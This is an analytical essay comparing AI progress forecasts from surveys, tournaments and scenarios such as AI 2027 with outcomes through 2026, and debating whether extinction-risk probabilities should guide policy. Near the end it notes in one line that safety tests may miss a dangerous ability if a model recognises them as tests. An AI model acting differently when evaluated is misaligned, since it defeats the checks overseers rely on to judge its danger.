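In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the forecasts from AI Impacts' first two surveys with what AI could do by 2023. Both surveys asked when AI would reach the same 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. The 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 dated six milestones too early and six too late, and Alexander found no bias in their answers. They expected AI to manage the history essay in 2023, the year he judged that it did.

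The 2022 respondents had six more years of evidence but did far worse. AI reached nine of the milestones earlier than they expected. ChatGPT achieved five of them three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected those five to take four to ten years. They also predicted that AI would not be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although it had beaten a former champion in 2019.

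Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a delay that sounds right for the task's difficulty, regardless of the current year. Between the two surveys, the expected date of a typical milestone moved three years later. Someone who always puts fairly hard tasks six years away can look very accurate in one survey and very inaccurate in the next.

However, the earliest date the 2022 respondents gave for any milestone was 2024, so in 2023 only forecasts that were too late could have been proven wrong. The 2016 group's record was balanced when Alexander scored it, but it has since got worse. That group expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and it did so in 2026.

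Users of forecasting websites have found AI difficult too. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often an event had happened before, but their advantage on the AI questions was only about 70% as large as on all questions. The AI questions may just have been harder. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

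### The 2022 tournament

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
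| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts look far more accurate than the superforecasters on these four questions. If the outcomes were independent, the combined result would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four outcomes, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones. On the olympiad question alone, the ratio is less than four.

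Over all the questions that had come due, the two groups were about equally accurate. Expecting little change made the superforecasters less accurate on AI but helped them on climate technology, which may partly explain the overall result. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, but the superforecasters expected less than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

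Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These formulas did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there was no sign that it beat extending the trend.

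### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict how AI would do by the end of the year. Most of the 421 participants found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than the 2047 AI researchers predicted in 2023. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

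The table uses scores published by Epoch AI. The last column shows actual progress divided by the progress the median forecaster expected. Progress is measured in log-odds, except for RE-Bench, whose scores are not percentages.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual / expected progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
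| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of a model's starting code, and 1 matches a human expert's result. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised some of the scores that respondents started from. People who answered early had therefore worked from lower scores.

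The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. On SWE-bench Verified, models made only half the expected progress and finished seven percentage points below the forecast. Scores near the top of a test are hard to raise, and Epoch AI found that all the models it had tried solved only 87% of the problems between them.

The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI suggests two reasons, based on the few dozen forecasters who explained their answers. Some did not extend the existing trend. Many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking would attract unwelcome attention.

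The same people were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, however, threefold growth, which was at the high end of what many of them assumed, would have produced only $19.2 billion.

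The forecasters also overestimated public concern. The median forecaster predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

Forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise the danger levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three levels rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to prove much. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give people with only basic training useful help with weapons. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, during the year, so nobody could score that question.

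### The 18 months to October 2026

Todd compared more recent forecasts with events, including several he had made for the LEAP panel in August 2025:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
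| METR's 80% time horizon | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd expected higher scores than most of the panel did on both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so most of the other forecasts were less accurate than his. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030.

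In November and December 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted even slower progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, with scores of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader of its report pointed out that this was five problems out of 15. Earlier models had each solved only one, though together they had solved three different ones. With so few problems, a score of 33% is consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 60%. The experts underestimated progress, but this result alone does not show that AI made five years' progress in a few weeks.

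Todd concludes that the public and the superforecasters underestimated progress by more than AI experts did. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and he thinks readers would have been better off assuming that anything these executives promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

He partly blames his errors on the acceleration that began in 2024. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, and he often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends. For three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given. The other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

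Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and several were his own, so the sample is not representative. He also scored many of them before their deadlines. AI can beat a forecast for the end of 2026 as early as July, but we can't know it has fallen short until the year is over, so scoring in October reveals underestimates first. His forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading companies by the end of the year may still turn out too high.

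LEAP's forecasts about famous mathematical problems are hard to score for a related reason. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI did so in 2026. The forecast gets a good Brier score of 0.16, even though few of those experts can have expected this to happen within about a year.

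Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and so far they have been right. This partly supports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark, quoted by Epoch AI, that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. The main evidence against his view is that customers have spent more on AI than even enthusiasts predicted, although this spending is still too small to change the whole economy much.

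### How fast reality is moving through *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's dated predictions with events to estimate a "pace of progress". A pace of 100% means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 50% means they are happening half as fast as predicted. For example, if something predicted to happen six months after publication happens after eight, the pace is 6 / 8, or 75%.

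| Date of scoring | Overall pace |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% |
| July 2026 (preliminary) | About 75% |
| August 2026 | 70% to 90% |

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The story was published 21 months before the start of that year. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months would become 32, so AI would fully automate coding in late 2027 and reach superintelligence in mid-2029.

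In February, OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind. The scenario had predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

The overall figure depends heavily on the method. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories of prediction, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and taking the median of those predictions gave 84%. On METR's time horizon, progress was 104% as fast as in a typical simulation from the group's 2025 model, but only 66% as fast as on the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

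The August rise from 65% also came partly from a change in method, so it does not prove that AI sped up. The AI Futures Project removed old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which progress had been slow. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI research five months ahead of the scenario, an effect that had been very unlikely under their own model.

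Some of the story's other predictions have been fairly accurate. It described the AI agents of 2025 as impressive but unreliable, and correctly predicted that personal assistants would struggle to attract users. It also placed the best Chinese models about six months behind the American ones, and the AI Futures Project found a gap of about seven months.

The scenario's largest numerical error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. In the scenario, China's government also merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a high priority by mid-2026, but the forecasters do not think this has happened. They graded their own work, but they have published a spreadsheet of predictions and outcomes that others can check.

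### Forecasts that were too fast

Some of the best-known predictions about AI failed in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent forecasts and had settled five by September. It counts only one of these as correct, Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site deliberately picks attention-grabbing predictions, so its one-in-five success rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general.

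In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training for the job. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there was still a shortage. The ledger's test of his forecast was whether demand for radiologists fell. But his literal claim was that AI would outperform radiologists, and it could do that at reading scans without replacing them, though his advice to stop training was clearly wrong either way.

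Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei predicted that it would be writing 90% of code by 2025. Neither prediction came true on time. Amodei's was too early even for his own company, Anthropic, which told investors that its models wrote over 90% of its code in September 2026. Judged by Anthropic's code alone, he was wrong by months rather than decades, which fits Todd's view of company leaders.

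Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 is also marked wrong in the ledger. Lifland and Kokotajlo, however, thought *AI 2027* was fairly accurate in predicting that AI would function more like an employee that year. Fair-minded judges can disagree because neither prediction defines how much work an agent has to do to count as a worker.

Even a fairly specific prediction can be hard to score. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reviews ten predictions about what AI could do that year. The writer had predicted that AI would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. During the summer's breakthroughs, the writer decided that this prediction was wrong, but later became less sure.

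Predictions often fail because the event happens later than predicted. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades them itself. Of the 69 it had graded by 2026, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It marked this as a miss in 2024, but someone did later spend that much.

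The report did best on companies' products and behaviour, where it scored 75% with half marks for partial successes. It scored only 38% on investment and on geopolitics. These percentages can't show whether the report is well calibrated, because its predictions come without probabilities. Being right about half the time would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance, but poor if each had an 80% chance.

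### Ranges that were too narrow

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who works on AI security, asked people questions about the future of AI and had them answer with 90% intervals, which are ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. If people judge their own uncertainty well, about one answer in ten will fall outside their intervals. Far more than a tenth did, so the intervals were much too narrow.

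The table shows how much wider such ranges would need to be if errors followed a bell curve:

| Share of answers that fell inside "90%" ranges | Width needed, compared with the original |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2.4 times |
| 30% | 4.3 times |

A forecaster whose 90% ranges turn out to be right only half the time needs to make them more than twice as wide. If she predicted that a milestone would arrive between 2028 and 2032, her range should have covered nearly ten years instead of four.

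Alexander found similar overconfidence in the 2022 survey of AI researchers. Respondents gave a year by which each milestone had a 10% chance of happening. By 2023, AI had reached nine of the 32 milestones, eight of them before their 10% year. Counting only the milestones reached exaggerates the overconfidence, but eight out of all 32 is still 25%, far more than the 10% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. That share can only grow as AI reaches more milestones.

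Errors in AI forecasts also tend to be correlated. A forecaster who misjudges the general pace of progress will be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue, so her mistakes will not cancel out over more questions about AI. For example, the 2022 respondents were wrong about five milestones because of a single product.

### What a record on benchmarks says about risk

The 2022 tournament is the best test so far of whether people who forecast benchmarks well also agree about the danger of AI. If they did, that would be a reason to take their view of the danger more seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

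The AI Digest survey had a similar result for timelines. People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the year's outcomes about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. As Epoch AI points out, two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter. Someone may expect AI to do very well on tests and still think it will take decades to replace workers.

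Good results in one year don't guarantee good results in the next. Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, but by March 2026 her new forecast of the time horizon already looked much too low. Several staff of the AI Futures Project also did well in 2025. Jonas Vollmer came tenth and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. This is evidence that people with very short timelines can forecast a year of AI progress competently, but it doesn't test their beliefs about superintelligence.

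Even if a reader decides whom to trust about extinction by their record on AI progress, her estimate of the risk might not change much. The tournament's AI specialists gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and its superforecasters gave 0.38%. A reader who trusts both groups equally would start with the average, about 1.7%. The experts had given the olympiad result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so by Bayes' rule her trust in the experts rises from 50% to 79%. If she applies the same weights to the extinction forecasts, her estimate rises to about 2.4%. However many benchmarks the experts predicted correctly, this method could not raise her estimate above their own figure of 3%.

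Errors about progress affect risk estimates more directly when a forecaster thinks the danger depends on speed. LEAP's experts, for instance, thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if progress up to 2030 was rapid as if it was slow. An expert who has since concluded that progress is rapid should move their overall estimate towards the one they gave for rapid progress. Benchmark results can show whether progress is closer to the rapid or the slow scenario, but not whether the risk estimate for rapid progress is right.

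Forecasts of smaller harms, such as whether models can help a novice make a weapon, are more relevant to catastrophe than forecasts of mathematics scores, and some come due within a year. The AI Digest survey suggests, from a small sample, that forecasters may underestimate these harms too. The tournament's next large set of questions comes due in 2030. It includes the question about Nick Bostrom and AGI, to which the experts gave a probability of 9% and the superforecasters 1%.

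## Whether such probabilities should guide decisions

A forecaster's record on AI progress is a poor guide to whether her estimate of extinction risk is right. Some critics conclude that governments should ignore such estimates. Defenders reply that nobody can decide how careful to be without a rough idea of the danger.

### The case against the numbers

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory or a good record, and that extinction forecasts have none of these.

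Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from past cases. Their estimate might vary by 20% depending on which accident data they use, which is accurate enough for their purposes. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with extinct animal species, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused would not help much either. As titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* points out, the result would probably be a very low risk, but for today's systems rather than the future ones people fear.

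A theory can help people estimate the risk of an event that has never been recorded. For example, nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Forecasters of AI risk have no comparable theory of how technology and governments will behave.

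A good forecasting record can't show that someone's estimates of rare events are accurate, because exaggerating those estimates barely affects the score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold, yet it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to show reliably that she was the worse of the two.

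Without any of these foundations, estimates vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about governments using such numbers in cost-benefit calculations, because with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development. They think a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a guess it can't explain to them.

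Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, is more concerned about how the public interprets these probabilities. He argues that most people who hear "10%" from a senior Anthropic researcher assume it is an expert estimate. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks and well-understood biology, but no one has comparable expertise in extinction from AI. Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, wants researchers to explain the dangers without giving numbers.

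Harford doubts that the "ritual exchange" of such estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about regulating AI and preventing a disaster. People also interpret the numbers very differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a technology optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call people optimists only if their figure was about a thousand times lower.

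### Which replies succeed

The best-known reply is that every decision implies a rough probability. A government that rejects a precaution acts as though the danger is too small to justify it or the precaution would not work, and refusing to give a number only hides that judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves advise governments not to restrict AI development, and expect restrictions to make a catastrophe more likely. A reader of their essay asked how they could be so confident of this if the risks are hard to estimate.

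This reply rebuts the idea that governments can avoid probabilities altogether. It does not show that anyone's estimate is accurate, so the objection about missing evidence stands. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable default, but government inaction would also expose people to a danger they never agreed to.

Another reply is that people can argue with a number. Gold agrees that AI poses "serious risks", but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 30% could both accept that phrase without noticing how much they disagreed. Once Christiano had put the risk of losing control within three years at 15%, others could compare his estimate with panel forecasts and ask him to explain the difference.

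This mostly answers Harford, as long as people then discuss their reasons. It is a weaker answer to Gold's complaint about false authority, because far more people hear the percentage than the reasoning. A researcher can reduce that problem, but not remove it, by describing the figure as a personal judgement.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts for more numbers, so that they have to separate what they know from what they don't. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

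| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much of the die do you know has a star? ("Belief") | 1/6 |
| How much of it could have a star? ("Plausibility") | 4/6 |
| What is your best guess of the chance of rolling a star? | 1/3 |

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three hidden sides. An expert who gives a 25% chance of extinction might have strong evidence both for and against it, with a quarter of the evidence pointing to disaster. Or she might have hardly any evidence, with 0.1% of what she would need to know pointing to disaster, 0.3% pointing the other way and 99.6% unknown. Lohn recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

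His questions would make Gold's problem less serious, because the public would hear how little evidence there was. Lohn accepts that they don't make the underlying judgements more reliable. They may not help with a decision either. In the second case, Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%, a range wide enough to support almost any policy.

### When the exact figure matters

Katja Grace thinks the exact figure matters less than the fact that many AI researchers believe the risk is not negligible. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay by a philosopher, makes a similar argument. It argues that dismissing the danger is unreasonable, whether people do so because they think the risk is negligible or because they think we should ignore it even though it isn't.

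This reply avoids much of the criticism because it does not require anyone to tell 5% from 10%. But "not negligible" is enough for only some decisions. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a forum post, asks whether anyone would reject a project at a P(doom) of 1–10% but support it at 90–99%. A commenter who sets such priorities for a living replied that reliable figures would be worth more to him than billions of dollars for reducing risk. Such figures could even show whether a policy such as racing to build AGI does more good than harm.

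A break-even calculation shows when each of them is right. A precaution is worth its cost if:

probability of disaster × share of the risk it removes × loss > cost

Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 100 years of the world's economic output, and a slowdown in AI development would cost 20% of one year's output and remove a fifth of the risk. The slowdown would then break even at an extinction risk of 0.2 / (0.2 × 100), or 1%. These inputs are all invented. The real estimates in the table range from 0.1%, which Lohn quotes for a group of sceptics, to 25%, which he quotes for a group of concerned experts.

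| Estimated risk | Expected benefit, as a share of one year's output | Worth the 20% cost? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (sceptics) | 2% | No |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022) | 7.6% | No |
| 3% (AI specialists, 2022) | 60% | Yes |
| 10% (Hubinger's minimum) | 200% | Yes |
| 25% (concerned experts) | 500% | Yes |

This decision depends on whether the risk is above or below 1%, so it is the same at 3% as at 25%. The superforecasters' and AI specialists' estimates lie on opposite sides of 1%, so their disagreement needs to be settled.

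Other precautions have other break-even points:

| Precaution | Cost, in years of output | Share of risk removed | Break-even risk | Choice between 0.1% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better testing and security | 0.001 | 5% | 0.02% | Always yes |
| Slowdown | 0.2 | 20% | 1% | Changes at 1% |
| Slowdown that works badly | 0.2 | 2% | 10% | Changes at 10% |
| Ban lasting decades | 20 | 50% | 40% | Always no |

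Grace's point holds for the first row, where anyone whose estimate falls within the range should agree. In the middle rows, the probability matters, but so does how well the slowdown works, which people discuss much less. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the danger, the slowdown isn't worthwhile at any level of risk.

The result also depends on how bad extinction would be. Someone who counts it as a loss of 10,000 years of output, because it would prevent all future generations from living, would support the slowdown at a risk of 0.01%. If the loss is infinite, any precaution that might help is worth any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God.

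Even a carefully chosen probability may be the wrong one to use, because the calculation needs the risk without the precaution, and many people's estimates already allow for some precautions. Another reader of the essay illustrated this with asteroids. If humanity were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the risk of an impact would be almost zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. For AI, even defining "no precautions" is hard, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them.

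### Scenario planning

Policymakers face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may get stuck with rules that don't work, and if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. Several official bodies have responded by describing a range of futures without assigning probabilities to them.

To show why this can help, Harford cites an example from a 1996 book by the strategist Kees van der Heijden. Planners at a major maker of mainframe computers had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but had not thought seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. Even a perfect forecast of the total would not have shown them that laptops and game consoles would supply much of it instead of mainframes.

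To build its first scenarios for AI in 2030, the UK's Government Office for Science chose five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI would be and who would have access to it. It gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed those that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five most varied and informative. The office then wrote a story about each, so that departments could ask how their policies would perform in it.

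The updated scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) include two in which AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In one, people stay involved in most work and the economy booms. In the other, AI displaces them and most of the profits go abroad. A government that knew exactly when AI would reach that level would still not know which of the two to prepare for.

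The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, produced the four scenarios that the safety report uses. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe progress that stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and say there is too little evidence to rule any of these out. The experts they consulted mostly expected progress to slow or continue, but considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

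Leaving out probabilities does not remove the need for assumptions about speed. In the fastest OECD scenario, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks in 2030. The underlying projection has METR's time horizon doubling in seven months at first, with each doubling 10% quicker than the last. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and show what other values would do:

| Each doubling is faster than the last by | Fastest scenario arrives |
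|---|---|
| 30% | 2027 |
| 10% | 2030 |
| 3% | 2034 |
| 0% | 2037 |

AI soon progressed faster than even the fastest projection. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes. Starting from there, the accelerating projection reaches three hours around the start of 2027, but AI reached that level by May 2026. METR revised its measurements in between, which may explain part of the difference. The safety report also quoted an expert forecast that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but AI passed that score in 2026.

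If progress is faster than the scenarios allow, governments may prepare for the right problems several years too late. Hobbs and colleagues warn that their scenarios do not cover every possibility, but a set that runs from "stalls" to "accelerates" looks complete, so governments may also feel safer than they should. The British office replaced its 2023 scenarios after three years because AI had changed so much, and departments that had based long-term plans on the old scenarios had to recheck those plans.

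### Choosing what works across many futures

In robust decision-making, a government also compares policies across the scenarios. It looks for a policy that does tolerably well in all of them, rather than the best policy for the most likely one. One way is to calculate each policy's "regret" in each scenario, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for that scenario. The government then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

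The costs below are invented, and include both harm from AI and the burden of the rules:

| Policy | Progress stalls | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Testing and emergency plans | 5 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Strict limits now | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 |

Testing and emergency plans are the better choice overall, although strict limits would be better if progress accelerated. This is similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who questioned their confidence added that policies should also help if the risk is high.

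Adding another possible future can change which policy has the smallest maximum regret. Suppose the government adds a still faster future, in which the three policies cost 300, 200 and 30. Their largest regrets become 270, 170 and 40, so the third policy, strict limits, is now the best choice by this measure. If the government had left this future out, it would have chosen a policy that fails badly in it.

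But the method gives the extra future the same influence whether its probability is one in three or one in a million. Someone has to judge roughly how probable that future is to decide whether to include it. So the argument that every decision implies a judgement of probability applies here too.

A rule can also fail because of how it defines its target. According to the safety report, if algorithms keep improving at the fastest rate consistent with current estimates, models could reach the same abilities with 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. A law that covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would miss equally capable ones trained with 10²⁴ or 10²⁵. A rule based on tested abilities would be more likely to cover those models, if the tests worked.

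### Commitments triggered by warning signs

A company or government can also decide in advance what it will do if a particular warning sign appears, which the safety report calls an "if-then commitment". For example, a developer can commit to strengthening its security, restricting access and monitoring use if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches the "critical" level, further development must stop until specified safeguards are in place.

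People who disagree about the chance of extinction can still agree on such a commitment, because someone who thinks the warning sign will never appear expects never to have to carry it out. Several developers acted on these commitments in 2025, adding stronger safeguards as a precaution when they could not rule out that new models had crossed a danger threshold.

However, the commitments are mostly voluntary, and a study of AI companies' earlier promises found that the companies had kept some better than others. The warning signs can also be ambiguous, as METR's review of Anthropic's July models showed. Tests may also miss a dangerous ability if the model recognises them as tests.

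Fast progress also leaves less time to build safeguards. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build them and measures danger by the time horizon. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a warning set at 30% of the dangerous level comes 12 months before that level is reached. If the horizon doubles every four months, the same warning comes only seven months before, and the company would have needed to set it at 12.5%.

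The company therefore still needs a forecast of progress to decide where to set the warning, though it can check and adjust that forecast every few months. If an ability appears suddenly, there might be no warning. To protect against that, a company has to build its safeguards before any test shows that it needs them, and pay for them even if the danger never comes.
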